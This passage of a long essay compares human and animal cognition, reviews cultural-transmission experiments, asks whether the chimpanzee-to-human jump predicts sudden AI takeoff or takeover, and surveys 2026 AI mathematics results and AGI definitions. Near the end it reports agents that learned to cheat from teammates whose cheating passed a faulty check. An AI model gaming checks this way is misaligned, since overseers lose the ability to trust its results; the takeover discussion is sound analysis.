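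The social result also depends heavily on one task, copying a demonstrated solution. Children scored 86% on it, chimpanzees 10% and orangutans 7%, over just three trials each. Without it, the children's social lead over chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20.

### Monkeys and ravens

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

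| Average score, % | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans | Macaques | Baboons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 | 54 | 69 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 | 67 | 66 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 | 46 | 46 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 | 53 | 69 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 | 59 | 57 |

The monkeys did about as well as the apes, although their brains are much smaller. Chimpanzees were clearly better than macaques only at space and causality, and the lead in causality came mainly from the stick, which no monkey used successfully. Macaques scored higher than both apes on the tests of understanding others' minds, but Schmitt and colleagues don't think macaques understand minds better. Looking where somebody else looks can be a reflex, and an animal can pick the cup a person is reaching for just because the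 hand is near it.

Ravens did well too. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) tested eight hand-raised birds at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months, though one stopped taking part during the second round. The ravens chose by pointing or pecking with their beaks. They already had their full abilities at four months, and their results were very similar to those of adult apes on every group of tasks except space. Pika and colleagues left out the stick task, which would have been a poor comparison for a bird.

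### Whether the tests measure what matters

If chimpanzees and macaques score about the same on a set of tests, then similar scores for chimpanzees and children on its physical tasks are weaker evidence that chimpanzees reason as well as children. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the physical tasks may have been too easy, and the social tasks too hard, to reveal differences among primates. Moderate differences would also be hard to detect with only five baboons and eight ravens.

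Another objection is that the tests favour humans. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that psychologists too often take human skills as the standard. Wild chimpanzees compete for food and rarely tell one another about things around them, so a chimpanzee has little reason to expect a pointing finger to be helpful. They also dispute that cognitive skills all go together, since many animals are very good at one kind of problem and poor at another.

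A score of 10% on the copying task probably understates what chimpanzees learn from each other. Other experiments show that they can pass a solution from one to the next accurately enough to keep a tradition going. As Schmitt and colleagues scored the copying task, an animal failed if it got the food out in its own way instead of using the demonstrator's method. The demonstrator was also human, though Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with their social tasks found no sign that a partner of the animal's own species made a significant difference.

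Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, presumably because people bred them to live with humans. Dogs have no technology of their own, so being good at reading people is evidently not enough to produce any.

The children's age also complicates the comparison, because an adult would beat a chimpanzee at nearly all the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues think adults owe most of their lead to years of learning from others, which special social skills made possible. But human reasoning might also take longer to mature. Pika and colleagues cite research in which children's abilities developed faster than those of chimpanzees and bonobos, which fits either explanation. Even the toddlers had already had a year of language. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to raise children without any culture, which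 would be unethical.

The gap in copying is still the clearest result, because it is far bigger than any of the others and appears in the comparisons with all four primates. A smaller gap could also have mattered. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) examines whether a small difference in communication could produce a large difference in what a species learns over many generations.

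A small improvement in how well a species retains techniques could greatly increase how many it accumulates. Suppose each generation invents one technique and keeps a fraction f of those it inherited. The total settles at 1/(1 − f), so a species that keeps half of them ends up with 2, one that keeps 90% has 10, and one that keeps 99% has 100. If retention stayed at 90%, each generation would have to invent ten times as much to reach 100. But f may itself depend on intelligence, since someone who understands a technique can work out a step that the teacher forgot.

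### The wheel experiment

To test whether understanding helps technology improve, Maxime Derex, Boyd and their colleagues asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll faster down one metre of sloping track. Each of the wheel's four spokes held a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. A wheel is easier to spin up when its weights are close to the hub. It gets a better start when more of its weight is towards the top, because that weight has further to fall. These aims conflict, since a weight near the hub can't also be high up.

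The students worked in chains of five, and each had five tries. Everyone except the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards, they said which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. They earned more money if they and the next person did well.

In 14 chains, the wheel's average speed on the last try rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth, close to the possible maximum of about 154. The average test score hardly changed, from 4.6 out of 10 to 4.5. People at the end of the chains had built better wheels without understanding them any better than those at the start, as the cultural niche hypothesis predicts.

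Another 14 chains also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only 6 got one that covered both factors, and 18 got an irrelevant one. A theory about one factor improved people's understanding of that factor but worsened their understanding of the other. For example, people who believed that only balance near the hub mattered built balanced wheels, so they never saw how an unbalanced one performed.

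However, the students had some useful intuitions, since they tended to put the extra weight on the side where it would help. The team accepted that these probably sped up the improvement. The experiment therefore shows that a device can improve while explicit understanding stays the same, but not that it can improve without any reasoning.

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud take the opposite view to Boyd's. They think researchers have neglected technical reasoning, the largely wordless ability to work out what physical objects will do. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they point out that students taking the Lille paper's test could also answer that there was no difference between the two wheels, though this was always wrong. Some students may have assumed that it would be right about a third of the time.

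If so, a third of the answers would have been wrong whatever people knew, and a real gain of 1.5 points over the chain would have been measured as a gain of 1. The Lille results are just compatible with a real gain of 1.5 points, because the margin of error on the measured change ran from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1. So the extra option could have helped to hide a modest improvement in understanding, but not a large one.

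In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the wheel in Lyon and used longer tests without that option. This time, understanding rose along with speed. They concluded that people need technical reasoning to acquire and improve a technique, and that this reasoning makes other people's work a useful source of ideas.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. Six chains followed the Lille procedure with written theories. In six others, the experimenter asked people to explain their reasoning as they went. In the remaining six, people passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Wheel speed rose in all three groups, and the differences between the groups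 had largely disappeared by the fourth person.

| | Lille | Lyon | Gothenburg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test of understanding | 10 pairs, with a "no difference" option | 24 questions, without that option | 10 pairs, without that option, and marks for written theories |
| Speed | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Understanding | No clear change | Rose | Test scores rose slightly, and theories improved until the fourth person |

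In Gothenburg, people who built faster wheels also wrote better theories, but they did no better on the test. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was flawed because people practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. The theories got worse with the fifth person, who knew that nobody would read them.

The better theories don't prove that understanding made the wheels faster. Each person read the previous person's theory, so good theories could spread by copying, just like good wheels. Every Gothenburg chain passed on theories, so the experiment can't show whether understanding would have grown if they hadn't been passed on. The Gothenburg and Lille results conflict less than they first seem to, because in Lille, too, the last person in a chain understood the wheel slightly better after inheriting a theory. In Lyon, people may have understood more because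 they had better wheels to learn from.

Högberg and colleagues conclude that the task can't separate social learning from causal reasoning. The task also leaves no room for invention, because participants can't add a fifth spoke or change the axle. They can only rule out bad settings until they reach a good one. They worked on a computer while an experimenter moved the real weights, and some were surprised that there was a real wheel in front of them. This is very different from how a hunter who has handled bows since childhood learns.

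### Teaching, copying and working alone

Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, gave 190 people a task with more room for invention. Each person had five minutes to make a basket from any of 13 materials, then carried as much rice in it as they dared over five metres. There were ten chains of six people for each way of learning from others, and another ten people each made six baskets alone.

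| What people could learn from | Last basket held more than the first | Later baskets that broke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their own earlier baskets | 10 of 10 people | 15 of 50 |
| Other people's finished baskets and results | 8 of 10 chains | 14 of 50 |
| Watching other people build | 8 of 10 chains | 10 of 50 |
| Advice from earlier builders | 7 of 10 chains | 1 of 50 |

The baskets improved about equally in all four cases. They improved even when people had only finished baskets to look at, although many theorists had thought that cumulative culture requires exact imitation or teaching. People changed more of the materials when the previous basket had performed badly, so they weren't copying blindly. Zwirner and Thornton think people used causal reasoning to work out how a basket had been made. But teaching made baskets much less likely to break, and taught chains produced six of the ten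 best final baskets.

Teaching may matter more for harder skills. Zwirner and Thornton describe an experiment in which chains of learners began with an expert maker of stone tools. Spoken teaching helped beginners, while watching the expert or examining finished tools did not. Teaching slowed the decline in skill along the chain but did not prevent it. Experiments in which people work with string and paper for a few minutes can't show how people pass on a craft that takes years to learn.

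The people who worked alone made baskets as good as those made by the chains. This is a problem for laboratory studies of cumulative culture, which by definition produces things that no individual could have invented. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, studied this problem with 570 students, who combined virtual resources into tools and used the tools to build totem poles. Some students worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days. Others worked in chains of four, with one session each, or in groups of two or four.

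The students who worked alone for four sessions easily beat the chains and groups given the same total time. Everyone had to remake earlier tools from a list of recipes before inventing anything new. By the last session, this took about 3 minutes for someone who had invented the tools herself but nearly 9 for the fourth person in a chain. Groups also wasted time because members often worked on the same problem at once.

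This is good evidence that handing over knowledge has drawbacks, but it doesn't show that a lone inventor would outdo a society. Derex and colleagues point out that the comparison gives one person as much practice as a whole chain, whereas real traditions last far longer than a human life. In some earlier experiments, groups outperformed the best individual when everyone had equal time. Derex and colleagues doubt that a laboratory experiment could test what one person might achieve alone in a lifetime.

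### When understanding helps

Knowing why something works is most useful when conditions change. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* describes chains of people who passed on messages about fishing. Where conditions stayed the same, people mostly told the next person which bait to use. Where conditions varied between generations, they also passed on which fish to aim for, even though they didn't know that conditions varied. This helped the next person choose suitable bait. But they often added outdated advice about bait, and only the chains in stable conditions increased their catch over six generations.

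Reasoning may also restore information lost in copying. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* tests this with people who received only part of the information, or a degraded version of it. The idea is that people who understand a device will fill the gaps in the same way and arrive at similar good designs. Copying and reasoning would then be hard to separate even in principle, because accurate copying would depend partly on reasoning. A brain-scanning study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others*, fits this idea. It found that people use brain areas associated with technical reasoning when they watch others make tools or teach toolmaking. This activity doesn't prove that they need those areas to learn.

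People's ideas about what should work can also keep a technique from improving. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, chains of people fed nutrients to nine virtual plants. The best solution was to give every plant one dose of the cheapest nutrient, but some people saw plants in different colours, which made more elaborate solutions appealing. These tended to persist despite being inefficient. The scores were partly random, so people could not easily tell from a single result that a favourite method was poor, as is also the case with much traditional medicine.

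### An experiment that would separate the explanations better

These experiments favour a combination of the two explanations. Young children copy what they see much more readily than other primates do, and adults can improve a simple device without getting better at explaining it. But all the adults in these experiments could reason, so the results don't show what copying could achieve without reasoning. The evidence counts against the view that every improvement needs an inventor who understands it, but is consistent with the weaker view that technology improves much faster when people have good ideas about what to try.

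A better experiment would vary reasoning and copying separately. Some people would see the wheel and its weights. Others would adjust the same wheel, hidden behind a screen, using four unlabelled sliders, some of which run backwards. They could still copy a good setting and change it slightly, but knowing about weights would not help them. In each group, some people would receive nothing from the previous person, some would receive that person's settings, and some would receive both the settings and an explanation.

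A computer program would also form chains by taking the best setting it inherited and moving one slider at random, which would show how much improvement is possible without any thought. After the fifth person, the experimenters would lengthen the track so that a good start mattered less. Each person would then have to design a wheel for the new track before trying any, which would test understanding through building instead of pictures.

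| Comparison | If copying does most of the work | If reasoning does most of the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible and hidden wheels | Improve at about the same rate | Visible wheels improve much faster |
| People and the random program | Reach similar speeds after the same number of tries | People are far ahead |
| First design for the longer track | Close to the old best setting | Already suited to the new track |

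This would still be a small problem with a fixed set of answers, so the experimenters should repeat the experiment with a task like the totem pole task, where one invention makes others possible. They should also include people with little schooling. University students have learned some physics from other people, so what looks like their own reasoning partly comes from culture.

Machine learners would allow a finer test, because researchers can change how well a program reasons without changing how accurately it copies. *Language and Experience* (2025), a step toward such a test, compares people and a computational model playing the same games, with and without advice from earlier players. It also includes chains of ten players, in which each player has two lives and leaves a message for the next. Such chains could show which mixtures of reasoning and copying can build up knowledge, but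 not which of them human ancestors had.

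## Whether the step from chimpanzee to human is a guide to AI

Some mixture of reasoning and copying took human ancestors from stone flakes to power stations. People who forecast AI often treat that history as a precedent, arguing that a modest change in an ape's brain led to an enormous increase in power, so a modest improvement on the human mind might lead to another. Russell's gorilla problem is one version of this argument. The precedent is useful only if whatever caused the increase in human power also applies to AI.

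### A single case

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, objects that the precedent is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but leopards still kill them, and chimpanzees haven't reshaped the forest to make it safer. If greater intelligence generally brought control, the cleverest species in each habitat should control it. Its writer, who admits to not being an expert, knows of no such pattern. Only humans seem to have crossed some threshold, and differences in intelligence matter much less between species on the same side of it. The post leaves open whether there is a second threshold above us.

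A reader of the post adds that people who expect the cleverer side to win tend to think of chess or Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Many real conflicts are more like the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. The one who swerves is humiliated, but if neither swerves, both die. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can beat a cleverer opponent, whose best choice is then to swerve. So the cleverer side doesn't always win, but this doesn't help gorillas, because they have no way of making a threat that people would take seriously.

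### Steps from zero to one

Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* draws the line between humans and other animals at symbolic language, which can represent complex concepts, and technology that each generation improves. Other animals have neither. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences and argues that they can't be repeated. A species can go from no physics to some physics only once. An AI system might predict the movements of the planets better than astronomers do, but astronomers' predictions are already very accurate. It might harvest more energy or store more information, but people already do a great deal of both.

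Vinding also thinks people could understand a superior AI far better than chimpanzees understand people. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who suggests that goldfish can't understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of a computer built around a star. We couldn't build one, but we can calculate limits on how much it could compute, and we know the speed of light would delay its messages to other stars.

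Both steps happened mostly between early humans and modern ones, as ideas passed between people and into books and tools. Vinding infers that a better brain inside one machine wouldn't set off anything similar by itself, so an explosion of capability in a single AI system is unlikely. He adds that this is no reason to be complacent about AI.

His argument is more convincing about understanding than about power. For example, an amateur who knows the rules of chess can follow every move a grandmaster makes and still lose every game.

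Grace used chess to argue that human ability varies widely, and Vinding also uses it to estimate how much room there is above the best human. On the Elo scale, a beginner starts at around 300, an "Expert" at 2,000, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882, the highest rating any person has achieved. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect program would be rated about 3,600. Carlsen's peak is therefore nearly 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below the estimate for perfect play. Yudkowsky's scale, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, would lead us to expect a small gap between a beginner and the best human and a much larger one above.

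But this ceiling may come from the rules of chess. Perfect play by both sides probably ends in a draw, so even a perfect player can't get far ahead of someone who is good at holding draws. An engineer or a general isn't limited to a fixed set of pieces and can bring in more powerful tools. A gap of 700 points is also large in practice. By the Elo formula, Carlsen could expect about 1.6 points from 100 games against the perfect program, or roughly three draws and 97 losses. If people lost 97 of every 100 conflicts with AI systems, being close to perfect would hardly help them.

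A related argument, based on Henrich's account of culture, came up in online discussion of a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, about how suddenly AI would overtake people. Humans built up their culture separately from other animals, which had nothing comparable. The first AGI will arrive in a world that already has universities and supply chains. If it added to knowledge only slightly faster than people do, it would be like a brilliant professor or a worker whom firms can copy. It would be extremely valuable to the human economy but wouldn't have its own civilisation. Its lead over us would therefore be smaller than our lead over apes.

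Humans were the first species to accumulate culture on a large scale, and they were probably only just good enough at it, since otherwise this would have started earlier. So there may be a lot of room for improvement. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* explains, raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of the chain of people who pass it on, from 10 to 20. At 99.9%, the length would be 1,000. On this measure, the step from 95% to 99.9% is much bigger than the step from nothing to 95%, which would be the one Vinding says cannot be repeated.

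Writing and printing have already made part of that improvement, however, since a textbook doesn't get worse when a printer makes another copy. The room for improvement that remains is mainly in passing on skills that people can't fully write down, such as a surgeon's judgement. A copy of a trained AI system includes whatever skills of this kind the original has.

AI also has an advantage in arriving late. Human foragers had to wait thousands of years for metal, but an AI system can use a steelworks on its first day if someone gives it access.

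### Why evolution's jump was so sudden

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the jump from chimpanzee to human was sudden for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI will suddenly become far more capable in many fields at once while the methods for keeping it safe stop working.

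In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. By Pope's rough figures, a brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If people passed on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. On this view, humans began to pass on a little of the learning that every earlier species had lost, without their brains suddenly becoming much better at learning.

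AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of training billions of small ones and deleting them, so they don't throw away learning on that scale. Pope therefore sees no huge stock of wasted learning that AI could suddenly start to use.

The figures are crude, because an adjustment in a brain and a change in a species' genes aren't comparable units. But culture would still be 100 times faster than evolution if Pope were wrong by a factor of 1,000, so his explanation of the human jump is plausible. It removes only one reason to expect sudden progress, and he names two others: AI systems might speed up AI research, and they might collect their own training data.

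People also still use AI in ways that waste some of its potential. An agent that works something out on the job often keeps only what it writes down, and it may not look at its notes. Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, had to be reminded of its own policy on lateness. If a company learned to combine what millions of running copies discover each day, AI would improve for much the same reason humans did, though probably on a smaller scale.

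### Limits that shaped human minds

Perhaps none of this history matters for AI. Whether humans became powerful by reasoning better or by sharing knowledge, AI systems might be better at it than humans are. They wouldn't have to follow the route humans took, because much of that route was a way around the limits of human biology.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives the clearest account of those limits. People have little time to learn. They live for less than a million hours, and they sometimes have to learn from one or two examples because waiting for more could kill them, as it could when learning to recognise a tiger. Each person also has only one brain to compute with, and people can't copy the contents of one brain into another.

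Griffiths argues that much of what we call intelligence is a response to these limits. The Rubik's cube is an example. Computers have found the shortest solution from every position, which never takes more than 20 moves, but the solutions fill a huge table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet. They aim for intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, because they can't search all the way to the end. A machine with enough computation doesn't need such goals.

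Culture is partly a remedy for the same limits. Teaching gives a learner better examples than she would find alone. Writing lets knowledge outlive the person who had it, and specialisation lets a group learn more than any member has time for. Griffiths includes corporations and scientific journals among these remedies. If he is right, a system without these limits might not need the remedies, so we can't assume AI must go through a long cultural evolution because humans did.

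The limits on how much text a person and a language model can learn from are very different. Griffiths calculates that GPT-3's training text would take over 5,000 years to read aloud at 150 words a minute. That calculation counts each token as a word, but a token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the figure should be nearer 3,800 years. Newer models learn from far more text. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, from birth to age 80, would read about 7 billion words, so Llama 3's training text would fill roughly 1,600 such lifetimes.

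The difference in communication is even larger. In 2019 the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, with little variation between languages. The largest Llama 3 model consists of 405 billion numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can copy the model in about 11 minutes, while sending it at the speed of speech would take about 5,300 years.

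As for computation, 10,000 instances running day and night total 1.68 million hours a week. That is about as many as 19 people work in careers of 50 years at 1,800 hours a year.

| Limit | A person | An AI system | What still holds the AI system back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Less than a million hours of experience | Text that would take 1,600 lifetimes to read | Physical practice and experiments take time |
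| Computation | One brain | As many instances as somebody will pay for | Cost, and instances that repeat one another's work |
| Communication | About 39 bits a second in speech | An exact copy in minutes | Models with different training have to exchange words |

These comparisons overstate the machines' advantage. The numbers in a model aren't the same as knowledge, and a single spoken sentence can tell an expert a great deal because she already knows so much. A copy also contains only what the original had learned. If one model has learned chemistry and another law, nobody can add the two sets of numbers and expect a system that is equally good at both.

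The reading figure also shows that Llama 3 learns language far less efficiently than a child does. A child has taken in at most about 100 million words by early adolescence and speaks fluently, so Llama 3 needed over 100,000 times as much text. Needing so much data isn't a problem where text is plentiful, but it is a serious one in fields where data are scarce, and Griffiths gives cosmology and particle physics as examples.

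*Limits to Learning*, another forum post, gives scarce data as its main objection to superintelligence. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days because it could produce unlimited data by playing against itself. There is no such short cut in the real world. An AI system that tried to take over the world would have had no practice at it and would probably fail conspicuously. The post presents a choice between having every research paper of the next fifty years and having an IQ of 200.

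This argument is a good one for robots, medicines and wars, where somebody has to find out what happens by trying things in the world. It applies much less to fields where a machine can check its own answers. In 2026 mathematics turned out to be such a field, much as Go had been.

### Whether AI only passes on what people know

One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines training a language model in 1950 with enough computing power and the right software, but no internet. The model probably couldn't have done much, because most of the knowledge in today's models comes from text written by billions of people.

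Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans took this further in *Science* in 2025, arguing that large models are best understood as cultural and social technologies, like print, markets and bureaucracies, which also organise what many people know so that others can use it. Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, has compared asking whether such a model is intelligent to asking whether a university library is intelligent. In a 2023 experiment, she and her colleagues asked people and models which object they would use to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but a teapot has a round base to draw around. Children and adults generally chose objects like the teapot. Most of the models did worse, apparently because they relied on which objects usually go together. The models dated from early 2023, so the result is poor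 evidence about those of late 2026.

The distinction between transmitting and inventing is still useful. Sahin, writing for the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes human culture in terms of Tomasello's "ratchet effect", in which people conserve existing knowledge while adding innovations. A library only conserves knowledge. If AI systems also add innovations, they contribute to culture as well as inherit it.

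Mathematics is the best test, because a proof of an open problem can't have been in the training text. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August, with results in geometry, cryptography and other fields.

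Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released several hundred results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, so the model succeeded on about 9%. About 63% of the results solve the problem completely, and another 27% solve special cases. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and had to repair 14. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service.

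The most important of these results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version that still has most of the same consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that, contrary to mathematicians' expectations, the proof needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, one of the mathematicians whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

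Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, similarly noted that the model which disproved Erdős's conjecture had used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, which could sound like support for Gopnik's side. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that he also thought no human should get the credit for the solution. Supporters of the cultural explanation describe human invention, too, as mostly the recombination of inherited ideas. *Limits to Learning* even describes Einstein's brain as the one in which the ideas of Galileo, Maxwell and Riemann happened to recombine first. If such recombination counts as invention for Einstein, it should also count for a model.

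So the claim that AI only transmits what people know is false, at least in mathematics. The models couldn't have started without human culture, but the same is true of Einstein. People also formulated the 4,000 problems and decided they were worth solving. It is much harder to tell whether AI can pose good problems, because no computer can check whether a problem is good.

AI's share of everyday research is harder to measure than its share of famous results. About half of new mathematics papers disclose some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine, and the real proportion is probably higher because some authors don't disclose it. At the leading AI companies, researchers now write little of their code. Neither fact shows how much of the thinking AI does. A mathematician who uses a model to tidy up a paper might make the same disclosure as one who pastes in a proof the model wrote,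 and writing code is only part of AI research.

In a comment reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky says the methods that succeeded in mathematics should generalise to anything you can definitely test, which unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. That is a reasonable worry, but AI research is harder to test than mathematics, if easier than medicine. A computer can check most proofs cheaply, whereas the only sure test of a new training method may be a large, expensive training run that takes weeks.

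### Whether AI systems build on one another's findings

Knowledge accumulates only if somebody uses the last discovery to make the next one. The best example so far of AI doing this is the full Riemann hypothesis, which was settled on 20 November with a person closely involved.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. His timeline begins with the method OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later with a more general form of the hypothesis. By his account, he decided to combine two quite different ideas and found the right setting for them, and Claude then far outpaced him. One of Claude's suggestions especially astonished him. The proof links together many copies of a construction called a theta lift, and to deal with primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X copies, which is 1,000 for primes up to a million.

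An idea from one company's AI had therefore led to a much bigger result by another company's AI in about six weeks, but it was a human expert who saw what to combine the idea with. According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent ones, needed its human guide. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The only first-hand account of how Alpöge and Claude divided the work is his own, so we can't tell how far Claude would have got without him.

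Other AI systems can already use the result, although hardly anyone understands the proof. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checking programs accept it. The code builds directly on only one existing library, Mathlib, written largely by human volunteers.

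Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide to it, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of AI systems from three companies. The guide still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. For now, mathematicians can safely use the theorem without being able to say why it is true, much as a cook can soak bitter manioc without knowing why soaking works.

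Henrich's model of skill suggests what might happen if AI systems passed on discoveries without people. Its formula for the change in a group's average skill was −α + β(ε + ln N). Exact copies of an AI system lose nothing, so α, the loss in copying, is zero. But they tend to try the same things, which makes β, the variation among learners, small. If 10,000 copies varied a tenth as much as people do, their average skill would rise by about 0.98 of the human β in each round. That is slightly more than the gain for 4,000 people with a skill of difficulty 8, and a round might last a few hours instead of a human generation.

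These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured α or β for AI agents, but they show why variety matters. If most researchers get their ideas from the same few models, human inventions could become more alike as well. AI might then slow the development of human culture even while adding discoveries of its own.

The model also depends on learners being able to tell who is best. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this without human judgement. The day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a colleague's 940-page attempt to prove the same hypothesis, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. Where the test is unreliable, learning from others can spread mistakes. In Vaid's experiments, agents quickly learned to cheat from teammates whose cheating had passed a faulty check. Some results also take time to appear. A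 thousand copies of Luna could share everything they learned about running a shop, but they would have to wait longer than a day to find out whether a book club had been a good idea.

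## How general intelligence is defined and what each definition leaves out

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition or a test.

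An AI system could meet some definitions of AGI and still have very little power, like an engineer alone on an island without tools. Other definitions are so demanding that hardly anything short of a civilisation would meet them. For each definition, we can ask whether meeting it would give a system the human advantage over the environment and, if not, what else the system would need.

### Performance in every possible environment

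Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared ten definitions from psychology and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". To turn this into a number, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns something to observe and a reward. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. An agent's universal intelligence is then:

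Υ = Σ 2^(−K) V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

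The table works through three environments with invented values.

| Environment | K | Weight | Simple learning program | Chess machine | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press two buttons alternately | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Give up a small reward now for a bigger one later | 5 | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Play chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Υ | | | 0.138 | 0.001 | 0.141 |

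The chess machine scores by far the lowest. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. But the person barely beats the simple program, because chess carries so little weight in the score. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and a power grid or a legal system would presumably need a far longer description. A high score is therefore good evidence of skill in simple environments, but very weak evidence of skill in any particular complicated one, such as Earth.

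Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score much higher on Υ than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. If they are right, something other than a high Υ made people powerful.

The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the ranking of agents depends on the programming language used to measure K. In a language with a two-bit command for chess, the chess machine in the table would score 0.25 and rank above the simple learner.

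Even a perfect agent can only choose among the actions its environment allows. Legg and Hutter describe such an agent, called AIXI. No real computer could run it because its definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is not computable. If AIXI could only print text, it would print the best possible text, but someone would still have to read it and do any physical work, such as pouring concrete.

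### How efficiently a system learns

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes roughly:

skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

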